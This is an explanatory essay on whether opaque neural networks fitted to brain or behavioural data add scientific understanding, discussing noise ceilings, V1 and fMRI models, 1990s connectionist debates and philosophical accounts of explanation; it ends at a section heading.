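# Whether a black-box model that predicts behaviour adds understanding beyond its data

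## Black boxes and the models fitted to them

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it turns one into the other. The brain is an example, since an experimenter can show a monkey a photograph and record which neurons fire without knowing the steps in between. Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers now often study such systems by training an artificial neural network to predict what the system will do. Many of these networks predict well, though the people who built them cannot say how. Critics complain that this only replaces one black box with another, and scientists and philosophers disagree about what an accurate but opaque model can add to the data it was trained on.

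The target system is the thing researchers want to understand, such as a brain area, a person making choices, or an AI model. A model is a second system, now usually a computer program, that stands in for the target and gives outputs to compare with the target's own. An opaque predictor is a model that is fitted to a target's behaviour or activity and predicts it well, although nobody understands the model's own mechanism. A system's mechanism is its parts, what they do, and how their arrangement produces its behaviour. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, make a related distinction between statistical and mechanistic models. Statistical models aim only to map inputs to outputs correctly, while mechanistic models try to capture the causal route between them, usually with components that vision science already knows,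 such as spatial filters. They count deep neural networks, the many-layered kind that dominates machine vision, as statistical models at best.

### Two ways of being closed

A system can be closed because nobody can see inside it, or because nobody can make sense of what they see there.

Researchers cannot observe most neurons in a living brain individually. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), often used with human subjects, tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel three millimetres on a side holds about 630,000 neurons, according to *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019). Electrodes can record single cells, but only a few at a time. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used a 32-channel probe to isolate 262 neurons over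 17 sessions in two macaques. They recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex.

A trained neural network has no hidden parts of this sort. It consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Anyone with a copy can read off every weight, and the activity of every unit for any input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has around 658,000 units, about as many as there are neurons in one voxel, though a unit is much simpler than a neuron. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that an experimenter can stop and restart a network, retrain it under other conditions, or knock out any combination of its parts and put them back. They also warn that researchers with all this access may still not understand how the network computes its answers.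 Wichmann and Geirhos attribute this difficulty to the way each decision arises from interactions among hundreds of thousands of simple units and millions of connections.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Better instruments would help neuroscientists study a brain, but even a complete record of its neurons and connections would leave them with roughly the problem they already have with a network, which is working out what all the numbers mean. Someone who studies an accurate network in place of a brain avoids the gaps in measurement but still has that problem.

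### How a network comes to predict a brain

In the V1 experiment, for example, Cadena and colleagues showed the monkeys 1,450 natural photographs, along with artificial textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. For every image, they counted each neuron's spikes (its electrical pulses) between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. This gave them a list of images, each paired with the response it evoked.

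A network receives the same images and outputs a predicted spike count for each neuron. Its weights typically start as small random numbers, and its first predictions are worthless. A cost function measures how far the predictions are from the recorded counts. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the cost, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the predictions are close to the recorded counts.

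A close match on the training images proves little, because a network with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore score the network on held-out data, the images and responses they kept out of training.

In the procedure just described the recordings shape the whole network. The other common method starts with a network that somebody has already trained on a task, most often recognising objects in photographs. The experimenters leave its weights alone, feed it the images the animal saw, and note the activity of the units in one of its layers. Then they look for a weighted sum of those activities that matches the responses of a given neuron or voxel. The usual tool is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the notation of Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods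 for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, the fitted weights are

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀβ

where X is a table with one row for each training image and one column for each unit, β is the list of measured responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction for a new image is the sum of its unit activities, each multiplied by its weight in P. Without some such penalty the method tends to overfit, since a layer often has far more units than the experiment has images. Cadena and colleagues, who used a close relative of this method with several penalties, saw their score fall from 0.52 to 0.33 when they removed them all.

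In a network trained on recordings, every weight is fitted to neural data, whereas a task-trained network learns its features from labelled photographs, and the brain data determine only how to combine them. If a task-trained network predicts well, its builders have learned that features useful for naming objects also help to describe the neurons, a result they did not build into the model.

### Noise ceilings and unfamiliar cases

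A neuron does not respond identically each time it meets the same picture. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues list the reasons for fMRI: noise in the measurement, bodily processes such as breathing, and changes in attention or adaptation that the model leaves out. A model that receives only the picture cannot predict any of this variation. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach in spite of it. To estimate the ceiling, experimenters show each picture several times, split the repetitions into halves, average each half, and correlate the averages across pictures. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, give the formula that turns this half-to-half correlation into a ceiling:

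ceiling = √(2 / (1 + 1/half-to-half correlation))

In an invented example, a neuron's two half-averages correlate at 0.39 over a set of held-out photographs, which puts the ceiling at 0.75. A model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the neuron's averaged responses, which is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 of the highest correlation any model could get. The square of that ratio is the share of the explainable variance that the model captures, 64%. The model was trained only on photographs, so trying it on line drawings is an out-of-distribution test, a test on cases of a different kind from those in the training data. For the drawings, the ceiling is again 0.75, but the model's correlation is 0.3. That is 0.4 of the ceiling and 16% of the explainable variance, a quarter of the share it captured on photographs.

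Even specialists can easily confuse the ratio with its square. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) describe a network from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to films from the picture, sound and transcript. The network reached 0.54 of the ceiling on average, which they report as 54% of the explainable variance. On Schoppe's reckoning, the share of explainable variance is the square of that ratio, which is nearer 30%.

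Attention to the ceiling also makes sense of the V1 results. Cadena and colleagues compared their two networks with two older models, scoring each by the share of explainable variance it captured on held-out images:

| Model of V1 | Explainable variance captured | Numbers fitted to the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model, one filter per neuron | 16.3% | 265,766 |
| Bank of hand-designed stripe detectors (Gabor filters) | 45.6% | 920,470 |
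| Network trained on the recordings | 49.8% | 167,858 |
| Object-recognition network (VGG-19) with a fitted readout | 51.6% | 4,250,278 |

The networks predicted best, but only modestly better than the stripe detectors, and none of the four models captured much more than half of the explainable variance. The object-recognition network did just as well with a fifth of the training images, while the network trained on recordings needed all of them. Such scores are most informative when compared with those of other models, because even a network with random, untrained weights predicts some brain activity better than chance, as Storrs and Kriegeskorte note.

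Out-of-distribution tests have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings from seven monkeys looking at 8,233 different photographs. Task-trained networks with a linear readout predicted the responses well when a random quarter of the images was held out. When the held-out quarter was instead chosen for an extreme property, such as the highest contrast or the most saturated colours, the models scored only 20% to 66% as high. These changes are small by human standards, and the models had already been exposed to many other photographs of the same sorts of things. In V1, however, models that Cadena and colleagues fitted only to textures, some of which were closer to visual noise than to any scene, predicted responses to natural photographs about as well as models fitted to the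 photographs themselves.

Larger data sets seem to help. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the shared core of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, then fitted the rest of the network to new mice. After fitting to recordings of a new mouse watching 16 minutes of video, the model predicted responses to drifting striped patches, which were absent from all its training data, at more than 0.55 of the ceiling. A model trained only on the new mouse needed over an hour of video to match that. Researchers use models like this one as digital twins, running experiments on the model in place of the particular animal it was fitted to.

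A model's score can drop on new material even if the model is not at fault. TRIBE's average correlation was 0.32 on a held-out season of the sitcom *Friends* and 0.21 on unfamiliar films, with a low of 0.17 on a silent Chaplin film. These correlations are not corrected for noise, and d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling from two other films, so some of the drop may come from noisier responses to the unfamiliar films.

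A more pointed test uses stimuli whose effect on the brain is already well known. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, gave TRIBE's successor, TRIBE v2, the flickering checkerboards and moving dots that laboratories use to map the visual system. The model located motion sensitivity correctly, with 22% of its most motion-sensitive points falling in an area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. But it had no map of visual position, a failure that average scores on films had not revealed. In a human brain, the left half of the visual field drives the right side of the visual cortex, but which half the checkerboard was in made no difference to the model's predictions. The likely reason is that the software averages the video features over the whole frame before they reach the part trained on brain data, which removes information about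 position.

### Bonini's paradox

Modellers faced a version of the problem with opaque predictors long before deep learning. In 1963 Charles Bonini, a business professor at Stanford, published a computer simulation of decision-making inside a firm. Bonini's paradox, which John Dutton and William Starbuck described in the 1970s, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as puzzling as the system itself. A perfect simulation of a brain, for example, would be about as hard to understand as a brain. A simple model is easy to follow but leaves out much of what happens.

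Models that are easier to understand tend to predict less well, but not always. In the V1 comparison, the simplest model was the worst predictor, yet the stripe detectors, which neuroscientists understand well, came within six percentage points of the best network. A model can also be hard to understand without being large. The network trained on recordings had the fewest fitted parameters of the four models, but Cadena and colleagues concede that neither network has a concise intuitive description. Wichmann and Geirhos would like simple models, but they accept that there may be none that adequately predicts behaviour as complicated as object recognition.

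### Deep networks as models of vision

Deep networks came into vision science from engineering. AlexNet, which was designed to classify images and not as a theory of the brain, won the main annual image-recognition contest in 2012. After training on 1.2 million photographs, it sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner.

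Within about a year, Daniel Yamins and colleagues were comparing such networks with monkeys' brains. As *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recounts, they trained thousands of networks of varying design to categorise objects and measured how well a linear readout from each could predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The network's final layer best predicted these neurons, and an intermediate layer best predicted those in V4, an earlier visual area. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) applied the approach to human fMRI, using 1,750 images to fit the readout and 120 to test it.

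At first, networks that recognised objects better also predicted neural responses better, which raised the hope that engineers would produce models of the brain as a by-product. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, began ranking networks by how well they matched neural and behavioural data. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks improved as models of the inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. At that point they explained around half of the neural variance, and more accurate networks have matched the neurons less well. A 2023 network that outperformed humans at the task was no closer to the monkey data than a small network from 2019.

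Some groups have since trained networks directly on brain data, as St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) did in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. Others keep the pretrained networks and replace the linear readout with something more powerful. TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) present in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained it on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 other people. After a little further training on each new person, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model fitted from scratch to the same person. The drawback is that the link between the features and the brain is now a deep network too, whereas in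 the 2010s it was a weighted sum that anyone could write down.

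## The argument that a second opaque model only duplicates the first

The complaint that scientists are replacing one black box with another is older than deep learning. Around 1990, psychologists raised an early version of it about networks that had only dozens or hundreds of units and learned tasks such as reading single words aloud. Neuroscientists raised it again when deep networks began to predict brain activity.

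### Networks that learned to read

In 1989 the psychologists Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that took in the spelling of a word and produced its pronunciation. The leading theory at the time held that readers looked up irregular words, such as *yacht*, in a mental dictionary and sounded out unfamiliar strings, such as *slint*, by general rules. Seidenberg and McClelland's network instead used layers of units, with no dictionary or rules, and backpropagation adjusted the weights between units until the pronunciations came out right. Psychologists called such networks connectionist models.

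McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help psychologists develop theories. A psychologist who simulates a theory starts with the theory and writes a program to test it, whereas someone who trains a network may end up with a working program but no theory of why it works.

Max Coltheart, a defender of the two-route theory, stated the difficulty more exactly in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*. He distinguished a network's layout, which its designers choose, from its functional architecture, the division of labour that develops during training. Psychologists want to know the functional architecture of human readers, but the functional architecture of a large trained network can be very hard to find. David Plaut and McClelland ran into this problem with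 a later reading network. They checked whether some of its hidden units, the ones between input and output, were reserved for irregular words, which would have meant that two routes had developed. They found no sign of this. But the network had 100 hidden units and its training list had about 700 irregular words, so there were too few units for each irregular word to have its own. Coltheart suspected that a larger network might have divided the work differently, and the modellers had chosen the number of units arbitrarily. He saw value only in models whose functional architecture a psychologist had specified by hand.

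*Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) summarises Seidenberg's 1993 reply to the critics. Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories, which organise experimental results and predict new ones, from explanatory theories, which derive the results from a few independently supported concepts. A connectionist theory of reading is meant to be explanatory. It combines general principles about how networks learn with facts about English spelling, so nobody has to work it out from the network's weights. Seidenberg also credited the reading model with a new link between the known effects of how common a word is and how consistently its spelling maps onto its sound.

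The dispute resumed in 1998, when Christopher Green asked what psychologists learn about a mental ability from a network that models it. Green treated every unit and connection as a theoretical entity, and found that there were far too many of them and that they corresponded to nothing in psychology. He concluded that psychologists learn little or nothing. The only remedy Green saw was to build networks as literal models of the brain, using only principles known to hold for neurons. Goldsmith objected that "theories are put forward by scientists, not by models", and that scientists can arrive at a theory by experimenting on their networks.

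His best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people with brain damage confuse words that look alike and words that are related in meaning. An earlier network had produced both kinds of error when its makers damaged it. Plaut and Tim Shallice then varied the network's layout, training procedure, task definition and scoring, and the mixture of errors survived nearly all of these changes. The one property the versions shared was that each word's meaning had become a stable attractor, a pattern of activity into which the network settles from any similar pattern. Plaut and Shallice thus had a candidate explanation of the disorder without deciphering individual weights. They needed a series of networks, though, because they could not have learned from one successful network which of its properties mattered.

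### The complaint in neuroscience

Deep networks were much larger than the reading models, and neuroscientists scored them against recordings from brains. Kay and Weiner (2017), in *Principles for models of neural information processing*, called them promising but said that substantial work was still needed to establish what type of explanation they offer, which effects they accurately explain, and how they operate. Thompson (2018), in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, contrasts Kay's view that researchers must understand a model before it can explain anything with the view of Jonas Kubilius, who wrote a commentary called "Predict, then simplify". Kubilius doubts that the brain can be described with only a few parameters. He suggests looking for simplicity in the processes that generate a complex system, since the principles behind a network's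 training are probably far fewer than its weights. Seidenberg had defended the reading model in much the same way.

A later essay, *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021), contains perhaps the clearest statement of the complaint, which Thompson presents as a view that supporters of deep networks often have to answer. Suppose researchers want to know what information some neurons in the auditory system carry. They build one model that uses the timing of a sound, another that uses its frequencies, and a third that uses both. If the combined model predicts the neurons best, the researchers have learned that both kinds of information matter. Now someone trains a network to classify sounds, and its features predict the neurons better than any of the three models. Nobody chose those features, so nobody knows what they represent, and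 the researchers now have two systems they do not understand, the auditory brain and the network.

Language researchers have made the same charge. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, write that some applications of data science merely replace the brain with another black box, and they cite Kay and the AI critic Gary Marcus in support. In vision science, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe a worry that modellers are explaining one thing nobody understands with another. In research on behaviour, *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (2025) asks whether deep Q-networks, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, can explain a black box such as the human brain when they are black boxes themselves.

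### The premises

The duplication argument, as this complaint may be called, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers do not understand how the target system works.
2. The fitted model is closed to them in the same way.
3. A model gives people understanding of its target only if they understand the model.
4. Everything the model holds about the target came from its data.
5. Therefore, the model adds no understanding beyond the data.

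Premise 1 only sets the problem, and critics and modellers alike accept it. The other three premises belong to two separate arguments.

Premises 2 and 3 form an argument from opacity. If people can learn about the target only by understanding the model, and nobody understands the model, then nobody learns about the target from it. This holds wherever the model's contents came from. Even if a network held every true fact about the brain, nobody could learn about the brain from it until someone understood the network.

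Premise 4 belongs to an argument from information. A network fitted to recordings has no other source of facts about the brain, so it cannot contain more of them than the recordings do. The same is true of a model simple enough for a child to follow. The argument also relies on the unstated and doubtful assumption that people's understanding cannot grow without new information. A student who sees why a theorem follows from its axioms understands more than before, although the axioms already implied the theorem.

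Two of the models of primary visual cortex show that either argument can fail while the other holds. The simplest model used a single filter fitted to each neuron. Anyone can display such a filter as a picture and see which pattern of light and dark excites the cell, so the argument from opacity does not apply. The argument from information still does, because every filter came from the recordings. The object-recognition network is opaque, but its features did not come from the recordings, so only the argument from opacity applies to it. A critic could rescue premise 4 by also counting the network's labelled training photographs as data. The conclusion would then be that the network adds nothing to the recordings and photographs together, which is a much weaker claim than the original.

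Premise 2 is only partly true. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, says networks are called black boxes because training sets their weights, which leaves their working principles mysterious even when they predict neural activity. Lindsay accepts that scientists understand a network's algorithm no better than a brain area's. But they can observe and alter a network far more freely than even the nervous system of the tiny worm *C. elegans*. The words "in the same way" are therefore accurate about how little scientists understand the two systems, but not about how much they can observe.

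There may also be more than one thing to understand. Colaço and colleagues distinguish the intelligibility of a network from that of the mapping between its units and the brain. Progress on one need not help with the other. Someone could work out exactly how an object-recognition network tells dogs from wolves and still not know how a weighted sum of 500 of its units relates to a neuron.

Premise 3 is somewhat intuitive, but critics who rely on it have to answer a question from Thompson's 2021 essay: if neuroscientists used to count a high predictive score in favour of a hand-designed model, why should the same score not count in favour of a network? The auditory example suggests an answer. Each hand-designed model embodied a hypothesis, and its score was evidence about that hypothesis. We can't tell what a network's score supports unless we know what hypothesis the network embodies.

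Some authors would drop the demand for comprehension. *Lost in translation*, a paper on predicting the outcomes of neurological illness, maintains that if only a network with a million parameters can specify a web of causes, then that network is explanatory even though it is incomprehensible. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "explanatory", but it does not refute premise 3, which concerns understanding, and understanding requires somebody who understands. The philosopher Emily Sullivan challenges the premise more directly in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that a model's complexity or opacity is not what limits the understanding people can get from it.

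Defeating both arguments would still not prove that a model explains anything. In 1885 Johann Balmer found, by trial and error, a formula for the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen:

wavelength = B × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

where B is a constant of about 364.5 nanometres. A schoolchild can understand the formula, and with larger values of n it correctly predicted lines outside the visible range that nobody had yet observed. Yet Thompson cites it as a standard example of a model that does not explain, because nothing in it corresponds to any part of a hydrogen atom and it gives no reason for the pattern.

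### What the critics conclude

People who talk of replacing one black box with another may mean that the new model gives no understanding at all, that it gives none without further work, or that it gives less than a simpler model would.

Green came closest to the view that such models teach nothing, at least about the connectionist networks of the 1990s, and Coltheart was nearly as critical of any network that trains itself. But Coltheart's own paper contains a counterexample. He had long maintained that no single procedure could correctly read aloud both irregular words like *pint* and invented ones like *zint*. Plaut and McClelland then reported that they had trained a network to do both. Coltheart conceded that, if they were right, a single procedure was possible, and only experiments on human readers could settle which procedure people actually use. An opaque network can therefore add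 a little understanding by refuting a claim that something is impossible, even if nobody knows how the network does it.

Most of the critics hold that an opaque model gives no understanding without further work. McCloskey is one of them, since he expected networks to help in developing theories. Forster, another reading researcher, argued in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition* that showing a network can do a task is not enough without a detailed theory of how it does so. Kay and Weiner's list of unfinished work suggests the same view. Ten Oever and colleagues hold that anyone who wants to explain brain mechanisms with a network must at least show that its operations and parameters relate to operations in the brain. On this view, premise 2 is true only temporarily, and the conclusion no longer follows once somebody has worked out how the model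 operates. That work can require a lot of computing, however. The researchers who used deep Q-networks wanted to remove individual components from the networks and test how well they then predicted people's behaviour, but retraining the networks would have required more computing than they could obtain.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that a model's accuracy trades off against its power to confer understanding, and that an opaque model gives less understanding than a simpler one. Tarhan, a cognitive neuroscientist by training, similarly writes in *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It* of being willing to give up some explained variance for principles simple enough to put into plain English. Ten Oever and colleagues agree at least that a simple box diagram can improve understanding of the brain even if it predicts the data poorly.

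The numbered premises do not support this conclusion, because they contain no comparison between models. The conclusion requires an alternative model, and the case for it depends on how good that alternative is. In primary visual cortex, the stripe detectors are a good alternative, and many people would accept their slightly lower score. For object recognition, there may be no adequate simple model.

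Crook and Kästner, who reject the trade-off, distinguish two sources of opacity in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. A network is opaque partly because training doesn't produce an explanation of it, and partly because any explanation would be complicated. This distinction helps explain why critics disagree about further work. Researchers who analyse a network after training might supply the missing explanation, but they cannot make a complicated one simple. Analysis can therefore satisfy critics who worry mainly about the missing explanation. It does not satisfy Chirimuuta, who thinks a trained network would still be far less intelligible than the older models even if scientists could write out all its equations by hand.

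### A copied brain, a table and two calculators

Three imaginary models, each an extreme case, make it easier to see what the premises get right.

The first is an exact working copy of a brain. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". An exact copy would pass every out-of-distribution test, and it would undoubtedly work in the same way as the original, since it would have the same parts in the same arrangement. But, as in Bonini's paradox, it would be as puzzling as the original, because it would include every detail without showing which ones matter. Nobody could tell from the copy, for example, which details a brain needs to recognise faces. This counts in favour of premise 3, because if even a perfect copy gives no understanding just by existing, an imperfect one is unlikely to.

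The owner could experiment on the copy, though. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* discusses such replica models, computer simulations that would include every nerve impulse, and suggests disabling the dopamine system in one to learn what that system contributes to. Researchers can stop, damage and restart a copy like this, which makes it much more useful to them than a second cat.

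A real proposal comes close to this thought experiment. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training networks on brain recordings and behaviour until they are indistinguishable from the animal, perhaps even in having conscious states, without explaining any of the animal's mechanisms. Mitelut calculates that recording from 128 sites in each of 15 rodents for two years would yield about 100 trillion measurements, close to the estimated number of words and word fragments used to train GPT-4. Such an emulator would offer less than an exact copy. It could match the animal's activity and behaviour without having parts that correspond to the animal's, so disabling one of its parts might reveal nothing about the brain.

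The second imaginary model is a table listing every input the target has received and the output it gave. The table is transparent, since anyone who knows how to find a row understands how it works. Premise 2 is therefore false of it, but the conclusion of the duplication argument is true of it, because the table is the data. The table cannot give an output for a new input. A table of a monkey's responses to 1,450 photographs has no row for the next photograph, whereas networks fitted to such responses predict responses to held-out images fairly well. Those networks must therefore contain something besides a list, such as a tendency to treat certain images as alike.

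Suppose the table covered every possible input. Even for black-and-white images of eight by eight pixels, it would need 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 18 billion billion, and a machine printing a billion rows a second would take more than 580 years to print them. The table would contain all the information about the target's behaviour and predict it perfectly, but readers would still have to find the patterns in it to describe that behaviour briefly.

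In the third case, someone owns two sealed calculators. Each has one button, and both display the same result for any number the owner enters. If neither calculator can be opened and the owner knows nothing else about them, the duplication argument is correct. The owner can learn nothing from the second that they couldn't learn from the first, so it is useful only as a spare.

Now suppose the second calculator is labelled "factorials", meaning that it multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 up to the one entered. The owner can check that the two calculators agree on many numbers and conclude, without opening either, that the first computes factorials too. This is enough for some purposes. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* recounts Sullivan's example of a climate model that has to compute factorials at some point. A scientist can use the model to understand the climate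 without knowing how the program computes them, as long as it does so correctly.

The label does not reveal how the first calculator works. A pocket calculator that cannot display numbers of 10¹⁰⁰ or more can show only the factorials of 0 to 69. One calculator could multiply each time while the other looked up the answer in a stored list of 70 results, and no test of their outputs would tell them apart.

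A network trained to recognise objects also has a label, in effect, because its builders know what they trained it to do. If it predicts neurons in the visual cortex, they have some reason to think that those neurons help with recognising objects. But "recognises objects" is less precise than "factorials", which determines the correct answer for every number, because it leaves open which features of a photograph the network uses. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network, which they can do because it is not sealed like the calculators.

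## Whether one must understand a model to learn from it

Premise 3 of the duplication argument is that a model gives people understanding of its target only if they understand the model. Philosophers of science disagree about what understanding is, and the premise is more plausible on some of their accounts than on others.

A model can predict a target just by giving the right outputs for held-out cases, whereas an explanation answers a question about why something happens, such as why a pendulum swings. Thompson adds that the quality of an explanation depends mainly on its relation to the facts, and that a description can be accurate without explaining anything, as when someone lists the markings of an animal species. Understanding is an achievement of a person or a scientific field, as when a student comes to understand a language or a proof. It differs from the feeling of having understood,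 which false explanations can also produce. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Many philosophers think that people understand a phenomenon by having an explanation of it. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) names Wesley Salmon, Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa among them. Khalifa holds the strongest view, that a theory of how people come to know explanations would capture everything of philosophical interest about scientific understanding. If so, premise 3 depends on whether people can get an explanation from a model they do not understand.

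### Accounts of explanation and understanding

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel argued that scientists explain an event by showing that it was to be expected, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Few philosophers still accept this account, and later accounts require more than prediction. An accurate predictor comes close to meeting Hempel's standard. As Chirimuuta (2020) notes in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, a follower of Hempel would be tempted to say that neuroscientists understand a brain area as soon as a network predicts it accurately, and that they lack only a feeling of comprehension.

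James Woodward holds that an explanation must let people answer what-if questions. An explanation of why a neuron fires when a bright bar appears should also let them say how it would have responded to a dimmer or tilted bar. People can use an opaque predictor to answer many such questions, one at a time, by giving it a picture of a dimmer bar, for example. On a stricter reading of Woodward, an explanation has to state how the response depends on the bar, which the predictor does not do. Chirimuuta leaves open which reading is right.

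Craver and David Kaplan hold that a model of this kind must describe the target's mechanism to explain it. The model's variables must stand for parts or activities of the target, and the relations among the variables must match the causal relations among those parts. Balmer's formula for hydrogen fails this test, and so does a network whose units correspond to nothing in the brain, however well it predicts. A model could pass without anyone understanding it very well, because the test concerns the match between model and world. Colaço and colleagues, who include Craver, cite Craver and Kaplan for the view that a model can explain something even if no one understands the model well.

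Henk de Regt focuses more on the scientists who use a theory. He calls a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations, a criterion he takes from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. For example, a simple model of a visual neuron adds up the light that falls on one part of the visual field. Anyone who knows this can say at once that more light there will make the neuron fire more. De Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly, and argued that it would not count as a scientific theory because nobody could grasp how it arrived at its predictions. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' training, so a theory that baffles one generation may be intelligible to the next.

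Catherine Elgin argues that people can gain understanding from models they know to be false. In her view, someone understands a subject if they grasp a broad body of information about it that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports reasoning and action. A model that distorts or omits most of the details may give them a better grasp of the subject than an accurate one, so long as it is true enough for the purpose. Henk De Regt also denies that understanding requires truth. According to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, his account does not require conscious awareness either, and he and colleagues have begun work on a benchmark that could measure understanding in both humans and machines.

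Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people can understand a system only through a description short enough to take in. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Writers of Go manuals have tried, but the rules left out of any short list still make a large difference to how well someone plays.

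A programmer can define an image-recognition network and its training procedure in under 100 lines of code, which students learn to follow, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Engineers had compressed networks trained on ImageNet, but could not readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could make sense of the compressed versions either.

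### The nerve impulse

A famous model from 1952 shows how these accounts differ. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were studying the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. They knew that during an impulse sodium ions flow into the fibre and potassium ions flow out, but not how the ions get through the membrane. They pass through ion channels, which are proteins with a pore, and nobody recorded the current through a single channel until Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann did so in 1976. Hodgkin and Huxley's main equation was

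I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) + g_Na·m³·h·(V − E_Na) + g_L·(V − E_L)

where I is the total current through a patch of membrane, V is the voltage across it, and C is its capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak of other ions. Each depends on how easily the ions can cross at most (g) and on how far the voltage is from the level at which their net flow stops (E). The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set how far the membrane is open. Each follows an equation of the form

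dn/dt = α·(1 − n) − β·n

where α and β depend on the voltage in a way that Hodgkin and Huxley worked out from their recordings.

They made those recordings with an electronic circuit that held the voltage fixed, which prevents an impulse. When they let the voltage in the equations vary freely, the equations produced an impulse of about the right shape. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 in the real axon. This was a demanding test, because none of the data they had fitted contained an impulse.

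For comparison, the table includes an imaginary sealed device that predicts every nerve impulse perfectly, much like de Regt and Dieks's oracle.

| Account | The equations in 1952 | The sealed device |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward: answers what-if questions | Yes | Yes on the looser reading, no on the stricter one |
| Craver and Kaplan: describes the mechanism | In part, because the currents were real but n, m and h stood for nothing anyone had identified | Unknown, because nobody can see its parts |
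| De Regt: users can foresee the consequences | Yes, with practice | No |
| Elgin: gives a grasp that supports reasoning | Yes | No |
| Lillicrap and Kording: short enough to take in | Yes, with four variables | No |

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, treats the Hodgkin-Huxley equations as both predictive and explanatory. A fast inward flow of sodium and a slower outward flow of potassium produce the spike, and the equations that predict its shape also show why it happens. Craver, however, has argued that the equations did not explain how the membrane's permeability changes, and Hodgkin and Huxley themselves warned that the equations could fit well and still be only an empirical description of those changes. For example, they raised n to the fourth power because this matched the slow start of the potassium current. Biologists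 later found that potassium channels have four matching subunits, but nobody could have known in 1952 whether the number had any physical meaning.

Much of this disagreement goes away if an explanation can be partial. Colaço and colleagues point out that a full account of the nerve impulse draws on several models, including those of channel structure, equations for the membrane's voltage and descriptions of the chemical signals that modify the channels. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations supplied one part of that account decades before biologists could supply the others.

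People can therefore learn a lot from a model before they know what all its variables stand for. But Hodgkin and Huxley understood their model perfectly well and the axon only in part, so the equations are not a counterexample to premise 3. The sealed device is a better test, and it passes only on the looser reading of Woodward. Trained networks fall between the equations and the device, since anyone with a copy can read every number in them but perhaps nobody can predict what they will do.

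### Chirimuuta's trade-off

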